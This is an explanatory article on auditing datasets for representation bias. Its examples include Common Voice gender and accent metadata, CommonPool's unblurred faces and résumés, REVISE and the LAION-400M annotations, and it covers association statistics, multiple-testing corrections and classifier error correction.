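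Sampling speakers measures something slightly different from sampling clips. Suppose 60 men record 200 clips each and 40 women record 100 each. Men are then 60% of the speakers but 75% of the clips. The share of speakers describes who took part, but the share of clips is closer to the mix of voices in a model's training data. An auditor who samples speakers but wants the share of clips has to weight each speaker by the number of clips they recorded.

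### Asking about many pictures at once

Sometimes an auditor only needs to know whether a dataset contains enough examples of a group for a model to learn from, not what share of the dataset the group makes up. *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets* (Mousavi, Shahbazi and Asudeh, 2023) calls a group "covered" if the dataset has at least a chosen minimum number of images of it, such as 50. A reviewer can easily confirm that a common group is covered by checking images until they find 50 members, but confirming that a rare group is not covered takes much more work, because the missing members could be among the unchecked images.

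Their method reduces the number of questions by showing crowd workers up to 50 pictures at a time and asking, for example, whether the set contains at least one woman. If the answer is no, the algorithm discards the set. Otherwise, it adds one to its count of women, splits the set in half and asks about the first half, then the second. If both halves contain a woman, the set contains at least two, so the algorithm adds one more to the count. If the first half contains none, the second must contain at least one, so the algorithm skips the question about the second half. It stops when the count reaches the minimum, or when there is nothing left to split, in which case the count is exact.

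Mousavi and colleagues illustrate this with 16 images and a minimum of three group members. The algorithm first asks whether the 16 images contain any member of the group, and the answer is yes. It asks the same about each half and gets a yes for both, which brings the count to two. In each half, the first four images contain no member, so the algorithm infers that the other four contain at least one. It then splits one of these sets of four into two pairs, gets a yes for both, and stops at a count of three, after seven questions.

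The researchers tested the method on Mechanical Turk with 1,522 FERET photographs, 215 of them showing women, and set a minimum of 50. In three runs with different checks on the workers, the method needed 71 to 75 questions, compared with 284 to 386 when workers judged one picture at a time. Three workers answered each group question, and the majority answer was used. Of the 660 answers, 1.36% were wrong, and none of these errors changed a result. The workers' pay and the platform's fees came to about $53.

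These savings are smaller than they look, because they are measured in questions, and a question about 50 faces takes longer to answer than a question about one. If the group is absent, workers still have to look at every image once. For the 14 million images in the full ImageNet, that would take at least 280,000 questions. If each took a minute, one pass would take 2.6 person-years, or nearly eight with three workers per question. This is less work than judging every image separately, but far more than checking a sample.

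A random sample would also have worked well in the live test. Women made up 14% of those photographs, and the minimum of 50 women was only 3.3%. Checking 100 random pictures one at a time would nearly always have shown that the share was above 3.3%, and workers would have looked at far fewer faces. Group questions have a clearer advantage when a group is near or below the minimum. In another experiment, with 20 women among 3,000 photographs, the method took 221 questions to establish that there were fewer than 50. A random sample would have needed roughly 1,000 pictures to establish this with 95% confidence.

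That second experiment also contradicts the paper's claim that the method needs questions for no more than 6% of the dataset "at the very worst case", since 221 is 7.4% of 3,000. The theoretical maximum of 115 questions printed beside the live results is also too low, because it uses base-10 logarithms in the formula *N*/*n* + *τ* log *n*, where *n* is the number of pictures per set and *τ* the minimum count. The method relies on repeated halving, so the logarithm should be base 2, which would give about 313.

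The error rate may not stay this low for rarer groups. Women made up 14% of the faces, so a set of 50 contained about seven women on average, and a worker had to notice only one to answer correctly. For a rare group, a worker may have to find a single face among 50 after a long run of sets without any. People are bad at this kind of search, and one wrong "no" removes the whole set from consideration.

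Auditors checking for several small groups can combine them in one question, such as whether a set contains anyone who looks Native American, Asian or Middle Eastern. If the groups together fall short of the minimum, each of them does too. If together they reach it, the algorithm has to check each group separately, and the combined questions were largely wasted. Mousavi and colleagues use an initial random sample of 100 pictures to guess which groups to combine. They found that this saved many questions in some simulations and required extra ones in others.

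The right minimum depends on what the model has to learn. In one experiment, a model was trained on 26,480 images of people without glasses to judge whether eyes were open or closed. It was 91.5% accurate on average but only 81% accurate for people with glasses, and the gap narrowed as the researchers added up to 100 images of people with glasses to each of the two classes. In another experiment, a model trained to recognise gender from white faces alone was only about one percentage point less accurate for Black faces. A minimum of 50 is therefore a convention, and meeting it doesn't show that a group has enough images.

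### Estimating the contents of 12.8 billion links

People can practically inspect only a sample of the largest datasets. DataComp CommonPool, released in 2023, is a public index of 12.8 billion web images and their captions. Looking at each image once would take about 9,500 person-years at the pace of crowd workers. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) studied a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million items, to find out how much personal information the dataset contained.

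CommonPool's download program blurs faces that a detector called SCRFD found in advance. To estimate how many faces SCRFD had missed, Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them, Rekognition found a face and SCRFD found none. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed human faces in 854, while 357 showed drawings and 234 had no face. At the same rate, 0.854% of the sample, SCRFD would have missed faces in about 109 million of CommonPool's 12.8 billion images.

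Hong and colleagues published a range of 100 to 119 million. The ordinary formula gives 102 to 117 million, but they made several estimates and widened each range to keep the overall risk of error at 5% (the Bonferroni correction). The sample covered less than one item in 100,000, but it contained 854 cases, enough to keep the margin of error under 10% even after the correction.

The range covers only sampling error, and the researchers describe their figure as a lower bound. The figure excludes faces that both detectors missed and images in which SCRFD found some faces but not others. Using the second detector to select images reduced the manual work from 100,000 images to 1,445, but left unknown how many faces both detectors missed. Most of the missed faces covered less than 400 square pixels, so many of these people would be hard to recognise.

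The blurring was biased as well as incomplete. Hong and colleagues compared 400 images in which SCRFD had missed a face with 400 in which it had found one. The missed faces were smaller, and their images were darker on average. This might mean that the detector works less well for dark skin, but image brightness also depends on lighting, and the researchers did not measure skin tone.

The researchers estimated the number of résumés differently, by searching all 12.8 million items for words such as "curriculum vitae". This produced 3,634 images, and 805 showed legible résumés or cover letters that weren't obviously fake. For 168 of these, they found an online profile or news article that matched the document in at least three details, such as job title and city. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 168,000 for the whole dataset, with a range of 136,000 to 200,000. This is also a lower bound, because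 the search terms were English and the text-recognition program had found only 68% of the words in a hand-transcribed test of 100 images. The true range is probably a little wider, because 20 of the 168 résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site and such copies form clusters.

Dead links complicate both estimates, because 21.4% of the links in the sample failed when Hong and colleagues downloaded it in April 2025. The résumé estimate assumes that none of the missing images was a résumé. If the 100,000 images in the face test were all ones that still downloaded, the face estimate assumes that missing images contained unblurred faces as often as the rest. In that case, it describes the dataset as collected in 2023, and someone downloading it in 2025 would have received about 86 million images with unblurred faces. The researchers compared the details stored with 1,000 working and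 1,000 failed links and found that the missing images had slightly more detected faces, so the losses were not quite random.

For privacy law, the presence of personal data can matter more than the exact amount, and the sample did contain real credit cards, passports and birth certificates. The sample could not show that other things were absent, because a kind of document that occurs 100 times among the 12.8 billion items would have had only about a 10% chance of appearing in it.

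## Counting what labels and metadata already record

Many datasets contain records that a computer can count in minutes, such as the star ratings in Amazon Reviews or the age, gender and accent that Common Voice speakers choose to declare. Counting these fields covers every item, so the result has no sampling error and shows small differences in frequency that item-by-item inspection misses.

However, a count can only use what someone recorded. An ImageNet picture normally has one label, so the labels can't show how often grass appears behind dogs. Auditors often fill such gaps with a model's predictions, which add the model's biases. In *SoUnD Framework*, a guide to analysing how datasets represent people, Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2024) therefore ask auditors to note which results come directly from the data and which depend on predictions, such as a guess at someone's age from a photograph.

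### Objects, people and places in REVISE

For images, the best-known tool of this kind is REVISE, a free program from Princeton University that first appeared in 2020. It takes a set of images and any existing annotations, such as object names, boxes around the objects, gender labels or the photograph's location, and lists unusual patterns involving objects, people and geography (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2022). It also runs a few ready-made models, such as one that recognises scenes, so some of its results depend on predictions.

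One of REVISE's object measures is size, the share of the picture that an object's box covers. REVISE sorts all the objects in a dataset into five size classes with equal numbers of objects. If airplanes were like other objects, 20% of them would fall into each class. In COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes, 77% were in the largest class, covering more than 9.3% of the picture. Most of the photographs showed planes close up on the ground, so a model trained on them may perform poorly on distant planes in the sky.

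For people, REVISE counts which objects appear with men and which with women, and also measures how far each person is from the object:

distance between the centres of the two boxes / √(area of person's box × area of object's box).

Dividing the distance by the size of the boxes roughly corrects for perspective, since a small gap between two small, distant figures can be several metres in reality. In OpenImages, another large photo collection, men and women appeared with organs (the musical instrument) about equally often, but the men were closer to them. Wang and colleagues looked at the pictures and found that the men were usually playing the organ, while many of the women were just in the same room.

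These results depend on the accuracy of the gender labels. Wang and colleagues looked at people who were tiny in the image or had no detectable face, so that an annotator could hardly have recognised their gender. Of those with a gender label, 77% in COCO and 69% in OpenImages were labelled "male". In OpenImages, annotators were especially likely to assume that such people were male on outdoor sports fields. A count that links men with outdoor sport therefore partly measures the annotators' assumptions.

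Wang and colleagues applied geographical measures to YFCC100m, a collection of 100 million items from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Its images come from 196 countries, and in about 47% of those countries, visitors apparently took most of the pictures. The researchers inferred this from the language of the captions and the content of the tags, which they call an imperfect proxy. A resident who writes captions in English for an international audience could be mistaken for a tourist, so the true figure may well be lower.

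Wang and colleagues leave users of REVISE to judge which patterns are harmful, considering the history behind a pattern and the purpose of the dataset. For example, the tag "mosque" in YFCC100m is 30 times as frequent in Iran as elsewhere, but this may simply be because Iran has more mosques. Leaving the judgement to users is hard to avoid, because the metadata don't record what the dataset should represent, but it can give them a lot of work. Díaz and colleagues warn that combining every characteristic of people with every type of content would produce an unmanageable number of results, so they recommend starting with general questions, such as whether the data show people at all.

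### Three measures of association

To rank patterns, an auditor needs to measure how strongly each feature is associated with a label. Suppose that 20,000 of 100,000 kettle reviews are negative, and that 500 of the 100,000 mention Kestrel, an invented brand.

| | Negative | Positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Kestrel | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Doesn't name Kestrel | 19,800 | 79,700 | 99,500 |
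| All reviews | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |

The *odds ratio* compares the odds of a negative review with and without the brand name:

(200/300) / (19,800/79,700) ≈ 2.7.

A value of 1 would mean no association.

*Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) compares the share of negative reviews among those that name the brand with the share among all reviews, and takes the logarithm:

log₂(0.40/0.20) = 1 bit.

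Zero means no association, and each extra bit means that the label is twice as common as expected.

The *z-score* measures how surprising the difference would be if the brand name had nothing to do with the rating. If *n* reviews contain the feature, *p̂* is the share of them with the label and *p*₀ the expected share, then

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*) = (0.40 − 0.20) / √(0.20 × 0.80/500) ≈ 11.2.

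Chance alone produces a z-score above 2 or below −2 about 5% of the time, and almost never one as large as 11.

The three measures can rank features very differently. Suppose the same reviews also contain a rare brand, Osprey, and the common word "but":

| Feature | Reviews | Negative | Odds ratio | PMI | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kestrel" | 500 | 40% | 2.7 | 1.0 | 11.2 |
| "Osprey" | 5 | 80% | 16.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
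| "but" | 10,000 | 22% | 1.1 | 0.14 | 5.0 |

Osprey has the highest odds ratio and PMI, but it has only five reviews, so one more positive review would change both a lot. Its z-score is also too high, because the formula relies on an approximation that fails for such small numbers. The exact probability of at least four negative reviews out of five is about 0.7%, which is unremarkable in a search through thousands of brands. The word "but" has a higher z-score than Osprey, although the share of negative reviews is almost the same with or without it. An auditor should therefore use the z-score to decide whether an association is real, and the odds ratio or PMI to decide whether it is large enough to matter.

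### Words that predict the label

In *Competency Problems* (2021), Gardner, Merrill and colleagues apply the z-score to every word in a dataset. They argue that in a good test of language understanding, no single word should reveal the answer, because meaning depends on how words combine. "Amazing" usually appears in positive reviews, but a reader can tell that "not as amazing as everyone claims" is a criticism. The researchers accept that the word is useful to a company that only wants to sort reviews, but object that a model can score well by detecting it without understanding the sentence.

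SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The three labels are equally common, so a word unrelated to the label would appear with each one about a third of the time. A test of about 28,000 words found that a very large number deviated from this by more than chance could explain. Some were obvious, such as "nobody", which nearly always appeared in contradictions. Others, such as "for", "to" and "near", appeared only slightly more often with one label but were so common that their z-scores were high. Earlier researchers had ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI) and missed many of these.

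Even slight associations between words and labels affected trained models. Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI single words as its only input. Words with high z-scores for a label raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with low-scoring words. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in whole sentences could differ.

More data make such leanings easier to detect but don't make them smaller. Gardner and colleagues' model of how bias arises assumes two equally common labels. The people who create the data discard a share *r* of the examples in which a certain word appears with one of the labels, so the other label's share among the remaining examples with that word is 1/(2 − *r*). If they discard 10%, this share is 52.6% instead of 50%. The z-score is only 1.7 with 1,000 occurrences of the word, but 5.3 with 10,000. In Amazon Reviews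 2023, some words must occur at least 10 million times. For such a word, a deviation of 0.08 percentage points would give a z-score of 5, so nearly every common word is likely to fail the test. The auditor therefore also has to set a minimum deviation.

Also, some words that predict the label are probably not a problem. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, compares "pizza" and "amazing" in the sentence "the pizza was amazing", assuming that the reviewers in a dataset happen to like pizza. Both words then predict a positive review. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the opinion unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Other reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as a complaint. A model that relies on "pizza" is therefore much more likely to fail on new data than one that relies on "amazing".

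The word counts can't distinguish these cases, and they can also miss words that matter. Suppose half of the positive reviews say "is delicious" and half say "isn't disappointing", while the negative reviews are split evenly between "is disappointing" and "isn't delicious". No single word predicts the rating, although changing any one of them reverses the meaning. Eisenstein shows that such perfect balance is very unlikely in real text, so almost every dataset will contain words that predict the label, and someone who knows the subject has to pick out the harmful ones. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) supports this view, arguing that in many language tasks the label does depend on some of the features that researchers call spurious.

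Eisenstein's distinction is more useful for auditing product reviews. "Amazing" naturally appears with five stars, but a brand name or city that predicts the rating is worth investigating. The word test is still an easy way to list words for a person to choose from.

### Testing a million pairs

An auditor who tests 1,000 words against 1,000 product categories makes a million comparisons. If none of the associations were real, about 50,000 would still pass the usual 5% test by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each association needs a p-value below 0.00000005, or a z-score beyond about ±5.45. "Kestrel" would pass easily, while "but" would fail. The correction limits the risk of any false alarm to at most 5%, but the auditor will miss many real associations that are weak or rare.

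An auditor who plans to check the findings by hand can accept some false alarms in return for missing less. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the expected share of false alarms among the reported associations. It works as follows:

1. For each pair, calculate the p-value, which is the probability of an association at least that strong arising by chance.
2. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
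3. Find the highest rank *k* at which the p-value is no more than *kq*/*m*, where *q* is the acceptable share of false alarms.
4. Report the first *k* associations.

If *q* is 10% and the procedure reports 2,000 of a million pairs, the cutoff is a p-value of 0.0002, or a z-score of about 3.7. Around 200 of the reported pairs would be false alarms, and a person could sort through the full list in a few days.

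The procedure's guarantee can fail when the tests depend on each other in complicated ways, as tests of words from the same reviews may. A permutation test avoids this problem. The auditor shuffles the labels at random, recalculates all the associations and notes the strongest, then repeats this 1,000 times. An association in the original data is unlikely to be an accident if it is stronger than the strongest one in 95% of the shuffles. This takes more computing time but no extra human work. Wang and colleagues use a similar test in REVISE to check whether a program can tell pictures of men with a certain object from pictures of women with it, or has only memorised the examples.

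None of these methods corrects for treating clustered items as independent. If many of the Kestrel reviews came from one angry customer with several accounts, the z-score of 11.2 would be far too high, and shuffling individual reviews would overstate the evidence in the same way. The auditor should shuffle whole customers, or whole speakers in a speech dataset.

### When a third factor reverses the result

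An association can be strong, pass every test and still mislead because of confounding, which *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) traces to a factor that carries information about both the feature and the label. For example, an auditor might count how many clips contain audible hiss among speakers with two accents. The counts here are invented:

| Recorded on | Accent A, clips with hiss | Accent B, clips with hiss |
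|---|---|---|
| Phone | 240 of 800 (30%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |
| Headset | 10 of 200 (5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| All clips | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) |

Across all clips, hiss is more common with accent A (odds ratio 1.9). But it is more common with accent B among phone recordings (0.8) and among headset recordings (0.5). The association reverses because speakers with accent A mostly used phones, which produce more hiss.

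Both comparisons are correct. The overall figure describes what a model trained on these clips could learn, though only an experiment on the model can show whether it did. Someone repairing the dataset needs the separate figures, which show that the fix is to collect more headset recordings of accent A.

Common Voice has no metadata field for the recording device, so an auditor couldn't separate the clips this way. The count would give only the bottom row of the table, with no sign that the other rows show a different pattern.

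### Who speaks in Common Voice

Even the fields that Common Voice does have are often empty. These are the figures for gender in the English part of release 25, from the datasheet that Common Voice published in March 2026:

| Declared gender | Clips | Share of clips | Speakers | Clips per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 1,114,005 | 43.3% | 18,513 | 60 |
| Female | 457,042 | 17.8% | 5,531 | 83 |
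| Other answers | 2,546 | 0.1% | 70 | 36 |
| Unspecified | 1,000,666 | 38.9% | 77,894 | 13 |

Women recorded 17.8% of all clips according to these declarations, or 29% of the clips with a declaration. Neither figure is a safe estimate of the true share. The 29% is correct only if women recorded the same proportion of the unspecified clips. The true share could be anywhere from about 18%, if men recorded all the unspecified clips, to about 57%, if women recorded them all. The data alone can't narrow this range, and collecting more clips won't help if people keep leaving the field empty.

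The range is wide enough to include a slight majority of women, which few people would guess from the 17.8%. The assumption behind the 29% is also questionable, because people who declared a gender recorded about 65 clips each, while those who didn't recorded only 13, and the two groups could differ in other ways too. An auditor could narrow the range by listening to a random sample of the unspecified clips or by having a model classify the voices, but both methods rely on how someone sounds, which doesn't always match the gender they would declare.

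The range is even wider for speakers. According to Common Voice, only 21.9% of them declared a gender, so women could make up between 6% and about 81% of the total.

The 21.9% figure seems slightly too low. The rows for speakers add up to 102,008, but the dataset has only 99,724 speakers, so some people appear to be in two rows. The rows for those who gave an answer add up to 24,114, but Common Voice counts 21,830 declarations. Both differences are 2,284. Most likely, 2,284 people recorded some clips with a declared gender and some without, and Common Voice calculated the number of declarations by subtracting everyone in the "unspecified" row from the total. In that case, about 24% of speakers declared a gender at some point.

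A share of clips is easily confused with a share of speakers. Mozilla Common Voice's datasheet for an earlier release, *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0*, lists 39% of English clips as having no defined gender. Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) used this release in *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* to study whether a model's representation of a voice reveals the speaker's gender, age and accent, but they reported the 39% as a share of speakers. Judging by release 25, the share of speakers with no defined gender was probably about twice as high. The researchers removed speakers with missing or unsuitable details and those with fewer than two clips, which left 11,209 of the 98,579 speakers, 80% of them men. Removing incomplete records is common practice, but the remaining data represent only the kind of people who fill in every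 field.

An auditor should count the speakers for each accent as well as the clips. Scottish English has 68,091 clips, nearly as many as Australian English with 69,328, but the Scottish clips come from 267 people and the Australian clips from 941. The Scottish speakers recorded an average of 255 clips each, compared with 52 for speakers of US English. A model trained on the Scottish clips may learn the speaking habits of these particular people and the sound of their microphones.

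Similarity among a speaker's clips also affects tests of association. Suppose hiss seems to be associated with the Scottish accent, with a z-score of 11.2. If each speaker recorded 255 clips and each speaker's clips were moderately alike (*ρ* = 0.5), the design effect would be 128. Dividing the z-score by the square root of 128 gives about 1, so the association could easily be due to chance.

### Pashto, where 98% of speakers gave no gender

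Rahman and ur Rehman found that 98% of the Pashto speakers in release 23 had not reported a gender, and concluded that nobody could assess the gender balance. This is true for speakers, but the share of clips can still be informative. By release 25, Pashto had grown to 5,314 hours, far more than English, and 98.3% of its speakers were still listed as "unspecified", but they had recorded only 36.7% of the clips. Speakers who declared themselves female had recorded 62.7%, and those who declared themselves male 0.5%. If these declarations are correct, women recorded between 63% and 99.5% of the clips.

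Just 275 speakers supplied that 62.7%, each recording an average of about 11,000 clips, or 12 hours of speech. The same figures confirm the problem with the count of declarations, because Common Voice reports that only 138 Pashto speakers declared any gender, about half the number who declared themselves female.

Pashto also shows that assuming missing answers resemble the others can be badly wrong. Jahani and colleagues analysed release 24, in which 57.8% of clips came from declared women, 0.3% from declared men and 42% from people who gave no gender. Ignoring the missing answers would make the dataset look 99.6% female. But when the researchers listened to 300 random clips without a declared gender, many of the voices sounded male. They described the exercise as illustrative and didn't publish a count. A count of those 300 clips would have estimated the share of male-sounding voices among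 the unlabelled clips to within 6 points. That would have narrowed the uncertainty for the whole dataset to within about 2.4 points, compared with a 42-point range from the metadata alone.

### Problems that metadata don't show

Counting can also show whether a language has enough usable speech. Lau, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets*, examined release 17 of Common Voice and two other collections, FLEURS and VoxPopuli. In Common Voice, the Zulu, Northern Sotho and Haitian Creole recordings each came from a single speaker. In 35 languages, the typical clip lasted less than four seconds. Taiwanese Southern Min had 21 hours of audio, but speech-detection software classified less than half of it as speech, because the prompts were so short that much of each clip was silence.

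Other problems were visible only to people who knew the language. Lau and colleagues asked native speakers of about 40 languages to review 100 random sentences, with their recordings, from each dataset that covered their language. FLEURS has a set labelled as Hong Kong Cantonese, but about 90% of its sentences are in Standard Written Chinese, a formal written language based largely on Mandarin, and the rest could be either. A tally of sentences per language would count all 3,120 as Cantonese. Comparing the sentences with each other would not reveal the label error, because it affects the whole set.

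Common Voice labels its Norwegian sentences as Nynorsk, one of the language's two written forms, but about 8% were in the other form, Bokmål, and another 14% mixed the two. Such differences can distort a speech recogniser's measured error rate. A model trained on Bokmål had a word error rate of 49% on these recordings, compared with 24% on the mostly Bokmål recordings in FLEURS, and many of the additional errors were only differences in spelling.

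Lau and colleagues write that automatic measures usually can't detect problems of this kind, yet they used programs that classify text to obtain the percentages for Cantonese and Norwegian. People who knew the languages first had to recognise what might be wrong, and then a computer could count how often it happened.

Each transcript in the Taiwanese Southern Min set contains every word twice, although the volunteer read it aloud only once. The contributors had to explain the cause. Some speakers read only Chinese characters and others only Latin letters, so the contributors had written each prompt in both. A check for missing transcripts would not detect this fault.

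## Labelling every item with a model

When a dataset's labels and metadata don't record a property, an auditor can use a model to label every item for it. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. LAION-400M is a public index of about 400 million web images and their captions. Developers use it to train vision-language models, which learn from images and text together and can label or describe pictures. The researchers labelled the apparent gender and apparent race or ethnicity of 199.9 million people. One person working at the crowd workers' pace would need 148 years to answer a single question about each of them.

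### How the LAION-400M annotation worked

The index contains only links, so Girrbach and colleagues used the 375.7 million images they had downloaded in September 2022. The object detector YOLO11 drew a box around each person it found. The researchers kept even doubtful boxes because they preferred a few extra boxes to missing people. This gave them about 277 million boxes.

The researchers then discarded every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels. To choose this limit, they shrank 1,286 pictures of people to various sizes and checked at what size a model's gender labels stopped agreeing well with human ones. The limit removed more than a quarter of the boxes, so the results leave out most distant figures.

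To label gender, the researchers first showed three small vision-language models (InternVL3-2B, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6-7B) a sample of three million boxes. Each model chose between "male", "female", "both" and "unclear". The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time because models can be biased towards a particular letter in a multiple-choice question. All three models agreed on about 73% of the boxes. LLaVA almost never answered "both", so a fourth model replaced it for that category.

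The researchers took 25,000 boxes for each answer from those on which the models agreed, although for about a quarter of the "both" examples only two of the three models agreed. They used 80% of these examples to train a smaller classifier, which needs much less compute than three vision-language models, and then used it to label all 199.9 million people.

Labelling race and ethnicity took an extra step. The researchers searched the captions for country names and related words, and collected a million boxes for each of seven categories. They kept a box only if all three models chose the category the caption suggested. All three matched the caption for 33.5% of the boxes in the "Black" category but only 2.7% in the "Latino" category. They trained a second classifier on 20,000 examples per category, plus 20,000 that the models had labelled unclear.

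### How good the labels were

One person checked the boxes in 200 images. All the boxes were correct in 82.5% of the images, 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5% had at least one person without a box. Girrbach and colleagues tested the detector on Phase and FACET, two photo collections with human labels, to see whether it missed some groups more often than others, as Yang and colleagues had feared for ImageNet. The differences were small and went in opposite directions in the two collections.

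The gender classifier was 97.2% accurate on boxes held back from its training, 95% on Phase and 90% on FACET. The first figure is the least informative because the vision-language models supplied the answers used to score that test. The test left out most of the boxes they disagreed on, which are probably the hardest, and counted any mistake they all made as correct. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the lower result on FACET to errors in its human labels. Several other models also disagreed with 10 to 13% of those labels, and some of the labels looked wrong on inspection. Their explanation is plausible, but models trained on similar web images could also make the same mistakes.

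Two people then labelled 648 boxes. For race and ethnicity, the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when two labellers always agree. Kappa averaged 0.638 between the people and the classifier, and was 0.654 between the two people. The classifier therefore agreed with a person almost as well as another person did, but the two people often disagreed about who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern. For gender, the classifier never confused men with women in this sample, but it sometimes predicted gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden and the human labellers had answered "unclear".

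Kappa doesn't show whether the errors favour one group. In the classifier's own test, it labelled White people "unclear" more often than people in other groups, so the researchers think it undercounts White people. They also found signs that it might undercount Black people. The two errors would partly cancel out when comparing these groups, but nobody has measured how large they are in the full dataset.

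### What the labels revealed

About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. About 28% showed White people, roughly four times as many as showed Black people, the next largest group. In more than half of the boxes, the person's race or ethnicity was unclear.

Girrbach and colleagues also looked at images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime. Men's share of these images was 57% higher than their share of the whole dataset. Black people's share was 51% higher and Middle Eastern people's share was 206% higher, while the shares of White and East Asian people were each 22% lower.

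These differences are large, but some of the Middle Eastern figure could come from classifier errors. The classifier's training examples came from captions that named countries such as Iraq and Syria, so it may have learned to treat military clothing as a sign that someone is Middle Eastern. Soldiers would then get this label too often, and their captions may well mention crime or terrorism. Checking two random samples by hand, one with crime words in the captions and one without, would show whether the error rates differ.

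The results on hate speech had a similar problem. A text classifier gave higher hate scores to the captions of women than to those of men, but its developers had trained it specifically to detect hatred of women and immigrants. Many of the high-scoring captions also belonged to pornography.

Girrbach and colleagues also used the labels to test how well the dataset's biases predict those of models trained on it. They took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the captions that contained it, kept the images showing only men or only women, and calculated the share showing women. They measured whether CLIP, a model that matches images with text, associated each word more closely with pictures of women or of men. For Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text, they calculated the share of women among up to 100 pictures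 generated for each word.

A straight line fitted to the dataset figures predicted 57 to 71% of the variation in gender bias between words in CLIP, depending on which pictures the researchers used for the test, and 63 to 64% in Stable Diffusion. The researchers summarise this as 60 to 70% of gender bias, but the figure describes differences between words, not the overall level of bias. CLIP tended to associate a word with men even when the word appeared about equally often with both sexes, and the percentage can be high despite this general tilt.

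The evidence is also observational, because nobody retrained a model on changed data to see whether its bias changed too. The Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of LAION-5B, which the researchers assume is similar to LAION-400M. InternVL3-2B labelled the generated pictures and also helped create the dataset's training labels, so its mistakes could have made the two sets of figures look more alike. Even so, the result suggests that simple counts of who appears with which word help predict a model's gender bias. The results for race were inconclusive, because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't White.

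### Why an accurate classifier can give a wrong share

When a property is rare, a classifier that is right about most items can still greatly overestimate how common the property is. Suppose 2% of the 100,000 items in a dataset have some property, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 (it finds 90% of these items) and a specificity of 0.97 (it correctly rejects 97% of the others). It flags 1,800 of the 2,000 items that have the property, but also 2,940 of the 98,000 that don't. The estimated share is therefore 4.7%, more than twice the true share, although the classifier is right about 96.9% of the items.

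The LAION-400M annotation probably has this problem for small groups. In a test with equal numbers from each category, the classifier found 91% of the Latino people, and 92% of its "Latino" labels were correct, so it must have labelled about 1.1% of everyone else as Latino. If 2% of the people in the full dataset were Latino and the error rates stayed the same, the classifier would label 2.9% of people as Latino, and 38% of those labels would be wrong.

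An auditor who knows the error rates can correct the share. If *p* is the true share and *q* the share that the classifier reports, then *q* consists of the true members it finds and the non-members it labels by mistake:

*q* = *p* · sensitivity + (1 − *p*)(1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms with *p* gives

*q* = *p*(sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and therefore

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

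In the example, this is (0.0474 − 0.03)/0.87, which is the true 2%. Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it when language models grade other models' answers, and measuring sensitivity and specificity on a hand-labelled sample.

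For rare properties, the corrected share depends heavily on the specificity. If the auditor assumed a specificity of 0.96 instead of 0.97, the corrected share would be 0.9%, and at 0.98 it would be 3.1%. Measuring the specificity to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 hand-checked items that lack the property.

The formula can produce a negative share if the classifier reports fewer cases than its false positives alone should produce, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative results with zero. That study used a language model to compare points from scientific peer reviews, and estimated a specificity of 0.968 after the model got three of 94 pairs wrong. With so few errors, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%, so the study included this uncertainty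 in its margins of error.

### When error rates differ between groups

The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same wherever the auditor applies it. Suppose 2% of the doctors and 2% of the nurses in a photo collection wear a hearing aid. A classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.97 for doctors and 0.95 for nurses, perhaps because it mistakes some earrings for hearing aids. It labels 4.7% of the doctors and 6.7% of the nurses as wearing one.

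An auditor who corrects both figures with the average specificity of 0.96 gets 0.9% and 3.1%. Nurses now seem to wear hearing aids more than three times as often as doctors, although the true rates are equal. The correction subtracts the same amount from both figures and then divides by 0.86, so it makes the false gap larger.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the bias from sharing error rates in this way grows as sensitivity + specificity − 1 shrinks. In one test, AI judges marked two language models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on the other's. In one case, after correction with the same error rates for both models, the result favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

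Fiedler's cases concern AI judges, but the same arithmetic applies to demographic groups. The auditor needs to measure error rates separately in every group the audit compares. Error rates from another dataset aren't a safe substitute, since the same gender classifier was 95% accurate on Phase and 90% on FACET.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the average of the model's labels over the whole dataset. They then add the average error that people find in a random hand-checked sample:

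estimate = average model label over all items + average of (human label − model label) over the checked items.

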